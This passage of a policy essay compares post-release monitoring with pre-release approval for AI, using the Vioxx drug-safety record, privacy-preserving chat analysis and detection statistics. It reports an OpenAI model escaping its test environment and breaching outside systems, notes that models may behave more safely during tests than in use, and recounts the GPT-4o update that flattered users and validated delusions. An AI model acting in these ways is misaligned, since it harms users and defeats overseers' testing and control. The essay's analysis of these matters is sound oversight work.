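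The broader idea of targeting is more persuasive than these particular criteria. Merck had a specific reason to suspect rofecoxib before it went on sale, so a rule based on suspected serious harm would have covered the drug. But somebody has to examine each product to learn whether such a reason exists. A law could require every developer to submit a short list of suspected harms and gaps in knowledge, and a full plan only if the list includes something serious. This would answer most of the objection, although developers would have a reason to leave items off their lists.

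Targeting would also save less work for language models than for other software. Coleman and Pencina treat language models as unpredictable by design, so nearly every medium- or high-risk medical device built on one would need monitoring. They expect manufacturers to join the registry voluntarily because device failures lead to lawsuits, but they acknowledge that it needs wide participation. Few AI health tools have surveillance plans, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not enough of an incentive.

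### Reading private conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. To learn whether a chatbot harms its users, a company usually needs a person or a program to read at least some of these conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small team that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with them. One woman felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

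Companies may also pass on what they find. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot judge how many were justified. The American digital rights group EFF warns that chat logs are tempting to law enforcement, and wants companies to insist on warrants and resist unlawful bulk requests for data.

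Private litigants want these records too. In December 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case, as Theodore Christakis recounts in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). Within three months the demands had grown to more than 100 million conversations, with identifying details removed. Christakis adds that users usually cannot tell who may see their chats, partly because companies disclose too little about sharing them with contractors, including for safety audits.

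A monitoring duty could lead companies to keep users' conversations for longer, because long-term studies need records from the whole period. Even if the duty didn't require companies to give the government any conversations, a court could demand whatever they had kept.

The main reply is that companies can study conversations in bulk without anyone reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few people or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysts see only descriptions and totals. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, the tool recovered the correct categories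 with 94% accuracy.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups each use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. One group found that people handed consequential tasks to the AI in more than half of the conversations the group studied. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that layered but informal privacy protections like the tool's can leak personal details, based on tests with a local copy of the tool and artificial medical chats.

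Anthropic also turns off some of these protections when it uses the tool to enforce its rules. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and that authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The method therefore does more to address privacy concerns about research than about enforcement.

It also leaves some of the most important safety questions unanswered. If one conversation in 50,000 encouraged self-harm, a sample of 250,000 would contain about five, and the tool would probably discard such a small group to protect privacy. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare events, cannot prove that a harm is absent and does not show what people do after a conversation ends. Each study in the 2026 pilot drew a fresh sample, so researchers could not follow the same people over time. The pilot also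 excluded business customers.

The results can also overstate problems. If researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even in harmless chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations.

Aggregate analysis resolves the privacy objection for broad questions about how people use AI. A company would still need consenting volunteers to study gradual harm to individuals. A law that required such studies without consent would justify much of the worry about surveillance.

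### Small companies and unwelcome findings

The computing needed to analyse conversations is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. At that price, a company could analyse a million conversations a month for less than $6,000 a year.

Staff time is likely to cost far more than computing. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's employees helped researchers refine their questions, legal and privacy teams reviewed each study, and staff checked every open-ended group before sharing the results. The work began in February, and Anthropic published its account in August, calling the process resource-intensive and slow for an AI company. Neither the computing price nor the pilot shows what a full monitoring plan would cost, but much of the work would be similar whatever the company's number of users. If a plan cost $100,000 a year, that would be $1 per user for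 a company with 100,000 users and a tenth of a cent per user for one with 100 million.

Chilson's warning that "paperwork favors the powerful" is therefore reasonable. Deployers could face an even harder task. Coleman and Pencina note that most hospitals lack the specialists to test AI, and that checking a sepsis predictor takes different expertise from checking software that diagnoses prostate cancer. They argue that if every hospital tested the same product separately, the combined cost could far exceed the cost of developing it.

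A law could reduce these costs by giving the main duty to the developer and letting deployers share results. It could also spare small companies the heaviest duties, as California's law does. But the number of users and the severity of the suspected harm would be better criteria than company size, since a companion app with ten employees might have a million teenage users. Deployers would still bear some of the burden, because a developer often cannot learn what happened to a patient or job applicant unless the hospital or employer records it.

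Recording a harm can expose a company to legal risk. Merck's memorandum about the missing VIGOR heart attacks came out in litigation, and another company might conclude from this that its staff should write less down. A duty to monitor could make that more tempting, because an unwelcome finding would both require action and help people suing the company. The company might respond by asking vague questions or running studies too small to detect anything.

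This argument is based on incentives, not on observed effects of monitoring rules on AI companies. Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. But liability alone already gives companies a reason to stay ignorant of dangers. The European Union's strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, should weaken that incentive somewhat. Injured people will still need evidence that a defect caused their injury, but they will not have to prove that the company was at fault, so it will gain less from not having known about a danger.

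A detailed plan fixed in advance makes such avoidance easier to spot, and the law can penalise a missing or inadequate study. Lawmakers could also stop claimants from using a company's own findings in court, but people with genuine injuries would lose important evidence. Neither measure helps much with harms the plan doesn't list. An engineer who notices an unexpected pattern could still face pressure not to investigate it, which is a reason to also give independent researchers access to the data.

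## The case for approval before release

Monitoring begins once people are using a product. Some advocates of stronger AI rules think this is too late for the worst harms. They also doubt that companies will take monitoring seriously unless a regulator can block the product's release.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026), in the magazine *Entrepreneur*, reported the proposal, which Hinton made on a podcast. IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) gives his remarks in Chinese. Hinton said that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement.

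Hinton wants developers to prove that their AI models are safe before releasing them, though he does not want to stop AI development. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him, the idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators that he had just attended. This requirement would reverse the burden of proof in proposals like the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

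Hinton guessed that only a year or two remains before the situation becomes much worse, because companies already use AI to improve AI. If that is right, a two-year monitoring study would finish too late to help. But a government could easily take two years to set up an approval agency, too. Much of a drug company's spending goes toward showing that the drug works, so the billion-dollar figure is a poor guide to what AI approval should cost. A cost on that scale would also exclude all but the richest developers.

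### Do plans make approval too easy?

Critics of drug regulation had already argued that monitoring can weaken approval. In October 2009 the EU was considering the reform that became its 2010 directive on drug safety. *Pharmacovigilance in Europe* (2009), a joint analysis from the French medical journal *Prescrire*, told lawmakers that risk management plans were "deceptive". It argued that companies used these plans, and promises of later studies, to sell inadequately tested drugs early.

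A company makes most of its money from a drug while the patent lasts, so it gains from testing less and starting sales sooner. A risk management plan lets the regulator reassure the public when it approves a drug whose risks are still unclear. The company can then use an unfinished study as a reason to keep selling the drug for a few more years. Prescrire added that companies generally did not do the studies they had promised.

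Prescrire also quoted the European Commission's department for industry, which wrote that risk management plans and later studies would allow "earlier product authorisation" and a faster return on investment. This is good evidence that the Commission expected the plans to speed up approval, but it does not show how much testing companies would skip.

The clearest example in the analysis is rimonabant, an obesity drug that raised the risk of suicide. European regulators approved it and at first responded to the danger only with a risk management system, whose details they did not publish. The drug left the European market in October 2008, about two years after approval. The FDA never approved it, because it considered the risks too poorly understood, and this refusal protected American patients better than the risk management system protected Europeans.

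Later evidence weakened another example, varenicline. Prescrire objected that regulators had left this drug for quitting smoking on sale under a risk management plan despite concerns about suicide. In 2016 EAGLES, an FDA-required trial of about 8,000 smokers, found no significant increase in psychiatric harm compared with a placebo or nicotine patches. The FDA then removed its strongest warning from the drug's label. If regulators had withdrawn varenicline in 2009, smokers would have lost a useful treatment because of a harm that the trial did not confirm.

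The FDA approved rofecoxib years before risk management plans became standard, so the drug does not show that such plans lower the bar for approval either. Prescrire cited it as a drug that was no more effective than ibuprofen and exposed patients to more risks, but left out that many people took it to avoid stomach damage. The example still supports the broader complaint that companies can win approval for a drug that is worse than existing treatments, because they usually show that it works by comparing it with a placebo.

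Regulators usually reply that some risks appear only with wide or long use. A company would need to test its drug on about 150,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 50,000. Prescrire itself mentioned harms that regulators identified as late as 30 years after approval, and no one could run trials that long before allowing a drug on sale.

This reply is a good reason to monitor every drug after approval, but not to approve a drug when a trial of reasonable size could settle a specific suspicion first. The 2010 directive warned that stronger monitoring must not lead to premature approval, but that warning doesn't specify how much evidence a regulator should demand. The pressure to approve drugs early continues. AI now helps companies find possible drugs faster, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will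 push for shorter or smaller trials, which could shift unresolved risk onto patients.

AI companies could also use monitoring plans to postpone studies until after release. Suppose a developer suspects that a chatbot's new memory feature makes some users dependent on it. A three-month trial with volunteers might answer much of the question, but a law that required only a monitoring plan would let the developer release the feature to everyone and promise a study instead.

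### Why the power to refuse may strengthen monitoring

A regulator that can refuse a company's next product keeps power over the company after approving its current one. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains how this works for drugs in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He defines approval regulation as a system that requires a company to run experiments before selling a product and lets the regulator use the results to decide whether to allow the sale. New drugs usually earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company has a strong reason to behave well towards the regulator.

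Suppose a promised safety study would cost $20 million, and the company expects its next product to earn $50 million a month. If the company skips the study, there is a 50% chance that the regulator delays the next product by three months. The expected loss is 0.5 × 3 × $50 million, or $75 million, so the company should complete the study. If the largest possible penalty were the FDA's maximum fine of $10 million in a single proceeding, the company would save money by skipping the study. All of these figures except the fine are illustrative.

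Requiring approval can also lead to more testing before release, because a regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would want for its own decision. Carpenter leaves open whether the extra testing is worthwhile. These claims are based largely on mathematical models, most of which leave out repeated dealings between a company and its regulator.

The power to refuse approval helps only if the regulator is willing to use it, and rofecoxib is a discouraging example. After VIGOR, Merck needed the FDA's consent to sell the drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and later for children with the disease. The FDA could have withheld consent until Merck started a trial designed mainly to study heart risk, but no such trial took place before Merck withdrew the drug.

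The incentive to keep promises to the regulator could be stronger for AI companies because they release models so often. A drug company may wait years for its next approval, but a company that releases a model every few months would soon need the regulator's consent again and would then face the consequences of any broken promise.

Frequent releases would make the regulator's job harder. If a company released a model every two months, a one-year study would still be running at the next five releases. The regulator would have to judge partial progress, such as whether the company had recruited enough volunteers by the agreed date. A six-month review would hold up several models, but a two-week review might catch very little. Companies could also try to avoid review by presenting new models as small updates, so the law would need a workable definition of a new model.

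The incentive probably carries over to the few companies that release frontier models regularly and expect to keep doing so. Carpenter also thinks approval is more feasible in an industry with fewer producers. The incentive would have much less effect on a developer that publishes one model and then closes, or on one that the regulator cannot reach.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for approval is strongest when a harm happens too quickly for monitoring to limit it. The damage from a slower harm depends on how long the product stays in use before someone fixes or withdraws it. If a chatbot seriously harms 100 people a month, monitoring that leads to a fix after six months instead of two years spares 1,800 of the 2,400 people who would otherwise be harmed. The other 600 may never recover, just as a heart attack from rofecoxib could leave permanent damage.

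Monitoring after release may not leave enough time to prevent a sudden catastrophe. If a model helped someone start a deadly epidemic, the epidemic could be the first confirmed case of harm. Monitoring might still reveal failed attempts, and a company that runs the model on its own computers could then block the people responsible. However, a company cannot count on a failed attempt coming first.

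Open-weight models are even harder to withdraw. After people have downloaded copies, the developer can publish a warning or a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Even a model that stays on the company's computers can have effects after it is withdrawn, because other developers may have used its answers to train smaller, cheaper models.

Refusing to release a model could be justified even when a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, or 100 expected deaths. A review that catches half of such models would prevent 50 deaths on average, so it would be worthwhile if the delay caused fewer than 50. A much larger catastrophe could justify a review even at a far lower probability.

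In practice nobody knows the probability. Carpenter points out that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. AI may cause harms that no one has yet imagined. If a vague fear of catastrophe were enough to refuse a model, a regulator could refuse every model. An approval law would therefore need to specify which harms matter and what evidence a developer must provide about them.

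Requiring approval only at release may also be too late. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and breached the systems of several platforms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton accepts that a stored model does nothing by itself and that the danger starts when a company runs it for testing.

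Hinton and more than 400 other members of the scientific community later signed a letter about such incidents (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They want an international body to set standards for containing models and to record every containment failure. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international board that would regulate testing as well as release. For the most dangerous models, the argument from irreversible harm is a stronger argument for regulating both than for requiring approval only at release.

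### Rofecoxib had approval

The FDA reviewed rofecoxib and approved it. The trials before approval were too small and short to settle the suspicion about the heart.

A stricter regulator could have demanded a better trial before approving rofecoxib. The trial in the reconstructed plan would have taken roughly 18 months and could still have missed a modest increase in risk. Meanwhile, patients would have stayed on older painkillers and had more ulcers. The delay looks worthwhile in hindsight, but if the FDA had demanded such a trial for every theoretical concern, it would also have held back many good drugs.

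Approval can make later monitoring less effective. Prescrire argued that committees find it hard to question a drug they have approved, so it wanted the people who monitor safety to be independent of those committees. The same precaution is sensible for AI, because an official who has told the public that a model is safe has a personal reason to doubt early evidence that it is not.

AI approval has a further problem that drug approval does not. A model may hide its abilities or behave more safely during tests than in use, a possibility 虎嗅网 raises in its account of Hinton's views. A developer could therefore honestly submit good test results for a dangerous model, and the regulator might discover the danger only from what the model did after release.

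### Releasing a model on conditions

A regulator can combine approval with monitoring by allowing a release on condition that the company completes named studies. In the EU, a company can already sell certain drugs under a conditional authorisation, which lasts a year at a time, while it gathers fuller evidence. Prescrire accepted such early access for patients with no good treatment, but objected to extending it to drugs that met no public health need.

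*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval before release for frontier AI models, with preparatory work first. Carpenter suggests governments could try parts of the FDA's approach without copying the whole system. Conditional release could be one of those parts.

| Suspected harm | Evidence before release | Condition after release |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model helps amateurs make biological weapons | Outside testers cannot get around its safeguards | Testers try again every month; the company suspends access if they succeed |
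| A chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it | A three-month trial with volunteers finds no serious warning signs | A one-year study, with first results after four months; no new teenage accounts if results are late |
| Hiring software marks down people who took time off to raise children | A test on past applications finds no large difference | A comparison of real applicants within six months; the ranking feature goes off if the comparison is late or confirms the harm |

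The developer of an open-weight model would have to provide nearly all the evidence before release, because no one could recall the copies people had already downloaded. It could gather some of that evidence by first running the model on its own computers, where it can still withdraw access, and publishing the weights only after the studies finish.

Permission to sell a product should expire automatically if the company's study is late, so that the company has to produce the results to stay on the market. Otherwise the company benefits from every month of delay, and the regulator has to act to stop an unsafe product. Regulators would still face pressure to renew the permission once millions of people depended on the product, but they could reduce that pressure by limiting the number of users until the results arrive.

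## Can monitoring find harms early enough?

Requiring a study as a condition of a product's release protects people only if the study gives an answer in time. The rofecoxib case can help show whether that is realistic, because researchers have since used medical records from the period to work out when the extra heart attacks would have become detectable.

### Rofecoxib in British medical records

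Moslemzadeh and colleagues did this with records from British general practices. They studied adults who were prescribed rofecoxib at least once between its British launch on 20 May 1999 and its withdrawal, excluding anyone who had already had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. Of the rest, 3,218 later had one of these events. The researchers looked for a link with the drug in two ways.

In a nested case-control study, they matched these patients with 10,745 controls, rofecoxib users of the same age and sex at the same practices. Everyone had taken the drug at some point, so the study compared current use with past use. About 42% of the patients had received a prescription in the three months before their event, compared with 37% of the controls. After adjusting for smoking, weight, other illnesses and some other medicines, the researchers estimated that events were 1.18 times as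 frequent among current users as among people who had stopped more than six months earlier (95% interval 1.08 to 1.29).

A case-crossover study needs no separate controls because it compares patients with themselves at earlier times. The researchers compared the three months before each event with up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients were taking rofecoxib in 42% of the periods just before an event and in 29% of the earlier ones. That gave a ratio of 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18).

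They then repeated both analyses using only data from the drug's first year on sale, then its first two years, and so on. The case-crossover study first showed a significant excess after two years, with a ratio of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). The case-control study first showed one after three years, with a ratio of 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). Its estimate after two years was almost the same, 1.48, but the interval included 1. After one year the estimate was 0.51, with an interval so wide (0.06 to 4.33) that it gave almost no information.

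The two designs have different weaknesses. A case-control study compares different people, so researchers have to measure and adjust for everything that makes some of them more prone to heart attacks. This one also used former users as its baseline. The follow-up of the APPROVe trial suggested that rofecoxib's risk may last for a year after people stop taking it. If so, the former users were still at some extra risk, and the ratio of 1.18 is too low.

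The case-crossover design compares each patient with themselves, so sex, genes and long-standing illnesses are the same in both periods. But, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, it is sensitive to changes in how often doctors prescribe the drug. If prescriptions are rising, patients are more likely to be taking the drug just before their event than a year earlier, even if the drug is harmless. The distortion was probably worst in the first two years, when some of the earlier periods would have fallen before the patient's first prescription. The ratio of 3.94 is about twice what APPROVe later found and is probably too high.

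The early signal doesn't seem to be only an artefact, though. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a 2025 Danish study in which Abbasi and colleagues used a variant of the design that corrects for rising use by measuring the same trend in people without an event. This variant detected the link with heart attacks after a year and a half, while an ordinary comparison of users with other people took three and a half years.

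The British launch was two years old in May 2001, 40 months before Merck withdrew the drug. But the VIGOR trial had already pointed to heart attacks in March 2000, so the British records would not have been the first warning. They would have been more useful for testing Merck's explanation that naproxen had protected the heart, because neither analysis used naproxen users as its baseline.

These studies, like the later analyses of pooled trials, look more convincing in hindsight than they would have at the time. An analyst in 2001 who checked 100 harmless combinations of drug and illness at the usual 5% level would have expected about five false alarms, and nobody could have told them from real ones at first. The analyst would also have had to choose the length of the periods in advance, and using one-month periods lowers the overall case-crossover ratio from 1.83 to 1.46.

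Some people would also have doubted the result. *The Fall of Vioxx (rofecoxib) and the Birth of Modern Pharmacoepidemiology*, from ISPE, an international society for research on drug safety, reports that several groups found a higher risk in patient records while rofecoxib was on sale. Sceptics, including Merck, denied that such studies could establish the risk.

### Why doctors' reports came so late

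Drug regulators have traditionally relied on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. These reports can miss a rise in an illness that is already common, and a rough calculation shows why.

At the rates seen in APPROVe, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would expect one heart attack, stroke or similar event about every two and a half years if the drug were harmless, and one about every 16 months if it were not. No doctor could notice that difference. *The Tell-Tale Heart* makes the same point about a hip fracture in someone taking a drug for stomach acid.

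Pooling the reports doesn't show how often a drug causes harm. At a workshop described in the Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Safety Science* (2008), the statistician William DuMouchel explained that a database of reports has neither a reliable count of the people harmed nor any count of the people who took the drug. Analysts instead check whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. If strokes account for 30 of 1,000 reports about a drug but only 1% of reports about all other drugs, the ratio is 3 and analysts should investigate. But this method still depends on doctors suspecting the drug, so the share stays low if they never connect heart attacks with a painkiller.

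*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared two sources of evidence on rofecoxib: medical records covering 30 million people in four European countries, and the World Health Organization's international collection of spontaneous reports. In the medical records, heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use as without it by the third quarter of 2000 (2.84 to 6.72). In the spontaneous reports, the link crossed the usual threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal.

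Most spontaneous reports linking rofecoxib to heart attacks arrived too late to help regulators detect the risk. Of 2,422 such reports, 93% concerned events that happened before the drug's withdrawal but reached the database afterwards. Patadia and colleagues think that publicity, and possibly lawyers, prompted people to report them.

The four-year gap is probably an overestimate. The method used on the medical records did not correct for other differences between users and non-users, and the ratio gradually fell from 4.8 at the end of 2000 to about 2, so the early figure was likely inflated. Patadia and colleagues add that analysts might have waited six months to a year for the data. The paper's three listed search terms for spontaneous reports also include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", a separate entry in the standard dictionary of side effects. If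 the search left those reports out, it made doctors look slower than they were. The basic finding is still believable because it follows from how doctors decide what to report.

One inexpensive way to get more reports of side effects is to ask doctors for them. Richard Platt, a Harvard researcher, told the workshop about an electronic record system that asked doctors whether they wanted to report a possible side effect whenever they entered an unexpected diagnosis for a recently vaccinated patient. Reports rose five- or sixfold.

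### Testing the data as they arrive

Researchers can find a harm sooner if they check records every month instead of waiting for one large study. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, so a sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 5%.

The statistician Martin Kulldorff developed a version that American researchers use for vaccines. It compares the number of events so far, *c*, with the number expected if the product were harmless, *μ*. When *c* is larger than *μ*, the strength of the evidence is:

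*c* × ln(*c* ÷ *μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

When events occur at twice the expected rate, the score rises with the number of events. It is 1.9 for ten events where researchers expected five, and 7.7 for 40 events where they expected 20. The researchers set a limit in advance and investigate if the score passes it. In the monitoring of one meningitis vaccine, two cases of a blood platelet disorder over 95 weeks did not reach the limit. The score would have reached it if the second case had come by week 12, when far fewer people had received the vaccine.

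Platt and colleagues tried sequential testing on rofecoxib, comparing it with naproxen in insurance claims from health plans with about 7 million members. The signal appeared after 28 heart attacks among rofecoxib users, which took 34 months to accumulate. Platt estimated that with data on 100 million people, the signal might have appeared in about three months, plus the time needed to prepare the data.

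The test needs roughly the same number of heart attacks whatever the size of the network, so a larger network lets researchers act after much less harm nationwide. If those health plans were typical of the United States, which had about 280 million people, around 1,100 rofecoxib users nationwide would have had heart attacks by month 34. After three months with the larger network, about 80 would have. The drug would not have caused all of these heart attacks.

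An FDA reviewer at the workshop objected that Platt already knew which illness to count and which drug to compare, and that a different choice might have hidden the effect. Platt answered that a monitoring system should mainly check for harms the regulator already has reason to worry about. This is a good argument for a monitoring plan, because someone who has listed heart attacks before a drug goes on sale can test for them from the first month without searching through thousands of other illnesses.

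A broader trial of the method gave encouraging but slower results. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks (2007)* applied sequential tests to old data from nine health plans. The tests detected four of five known harms, 13 to 39 months after surveillance began, and raised no false alarms for two drug-illness pairs with no known link. Two pairs are too few to show how often false alarms would occur in practice.

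Congress wrote this approach into the 2007 law that strengthened the FDA. The FDA's *The Sentinel Initiative* (2008) describes the plan for a national system to search electronic health data, with legal targets of 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. By 2016 the system covered 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues. *The Sentinel Initiative* says the system's main advantages over voluntary reports are that its data show how many people took a drug and let analysts adjust for differences between them.

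Large databases can raise false alarms. In one case that Platt described, a new vaccine seemed to cause bleeding in the gut, but after a long investigation, researchers found that doctors had changed which diagnostic codes they used. Harms that develop slowly are also difficult to detect. *Signal detection for recently approved products* tested a method that, like the case-crossover design, compares patients with themselves. In the main analysis, the method detected every sudden harm in the test but was less successful with slow ones. More patients cannot solve this problem completely, because if a drug takes three years to cause an illness, even 100 million users will not reveal it in three months.

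### How many people a study needs

Even when no cases of a harm have been seen, we can estimate an upper limit on how common it is. If the harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we set this chance to 5% and assume *p* is small, *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is the upper limit in the rule of thumb for drug trials.

Finding no cases of a rare harm may not rule out a large increase in risk. By about late 2006, doctors had reported 15 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks of the same meningitis vaccine. Researchers checked about 100,000 doses in a health-plan database and found no cases, but the true rate could still have been up to 3 per 100,000. Without any vaccine, the disorder affects 1 or 2 people in 100,000 a year, or perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 in six weeks. The vaccine could therefore have raised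 the risk more than tenfold without any cases appearing in those 100,000 doses.

If a harm also happens to people who do not use the product, researchers need a comparison group. Let *p*₁ be the rate without the product and *p*₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

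The 0.84 sets the 80% chance of success.

| Rate without the product | Rate with it | People needed per group | Expected cases in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 1.5% | 3,100 | 70 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 70 |
| 0.75% | 0.9% | 57,000 | 940 |

The top row is close to the yearly rates in APPROVe. Detecting a doubling takes about 70 cases whether the harm is common or rare, but it takes far more people to produce those cases when the harm is rare. Even when a harm is common, a small increase is hard to detect. Detecting a rise of one fifth takes a study about 18 times as large as detecting a doubling.

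These figures assume that people are assigned to groups at random. If people instead choose whether to use a product, the groups may differ from the start, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without removing any bias this causes.

The largest AI companies can reach large sample sizes much faster than drug companies. A drug company may take years to recruit a few thousand patients, while a popular chatbot can have 235,000 new users in a day. An AI company can also give a new version to a random sample of its users and compare them with the rest. So the main difficulty for these companies is usually deciding what to measure and being able to observe it.

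### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how monitoring can go wrong. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had run automatic tests of the update on mathematics, coding and general conversation. Its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff had spent time talking with the model. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of real users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

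The update did well in automatic tests, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests before release specifically measured it. In the language of drug plans, sycophancy was a potential risk with no study assigned to it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

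The A/B test had a random comparison group, which researchers studying rofecoxib's effects in patient records lacked. But it measured whether people liked the answers, partly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so it would not detect a model that had become too eager to please them. OpenAI had also begun using feedback from those buttons to train the model, and later concluded that this had probably helped to make it sycophantic.

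OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with more than four years between VIGOR's results and rofecoxib's withdrawal.

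This is good evidence that a company can quickly reverse a visible change in a product it runs on its own computers, but weaker evidence that monitoring works in general. The change was sudden, almost anyone could see it in a single conversation, and users remembered how the model behaved the week before. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of several updates, users would have had no clear point of comparison. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

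Nobody knows whether the update harmed anyone before its quick reversal, because OpenAI detected a change in the model's answers rather than an effect on users. A monitoring plan that listed sycophancy might have helped more before the release than after it, by requiring a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since added one to its checks.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Six months later, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for an average week:

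| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Per million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.03% |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added to get a total. OpenAI says the figures are also uncertain because anything so rare is hard to measure. For example, if 700 in every million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the company's software found 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else, it would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The measured rate would then be 0.16%, more than twice the true one. These error rates are invented, but they show how a small change in the software could look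 like a change in users' mental health. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these for this kind of reason.

Even perfect figures would not show that ChatGPT causes distress. A rate of 0.15% could mean that the chatbot makes some people suicidal, that suicidal people turn to it for someone to talk to, or that its users have such thoughts about as often as anyone else. The chatbot might even be helping. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people without it.

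Evidence suggests that many people are distressed before they turn to AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which almost half of the AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help, compared with nearly a third of all adult users of generative AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore make chatbots look dangerous even if they had no effect, just as heart medicine would look dangerous because people who take it have more heart attacks than people who do not.

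OpenAI estimated that, after an update to its GPT-5 model in October 2025, answers that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on hard examples found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These comparisons cover only what the models wrote, so while it is reasonable to hope that fewer people came to harm, showing that would require separate evidence.

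A company could get closer to that evidence by giving a feature to a randomly chosen group of users. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. OpenAI could switch memory on for one random group of new users and leave it off for another, then compare how many showed signs of emotional attachment after three months. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.3% would take about 15,700 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% would take about 1.1 million in each, which is impossible for most drug trials but feasible for ChatGPT. The result would show the effect of memory but not the effect of chatbots in general, because everyone in both groups would be using one.

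### What the evidence from 2026 adds

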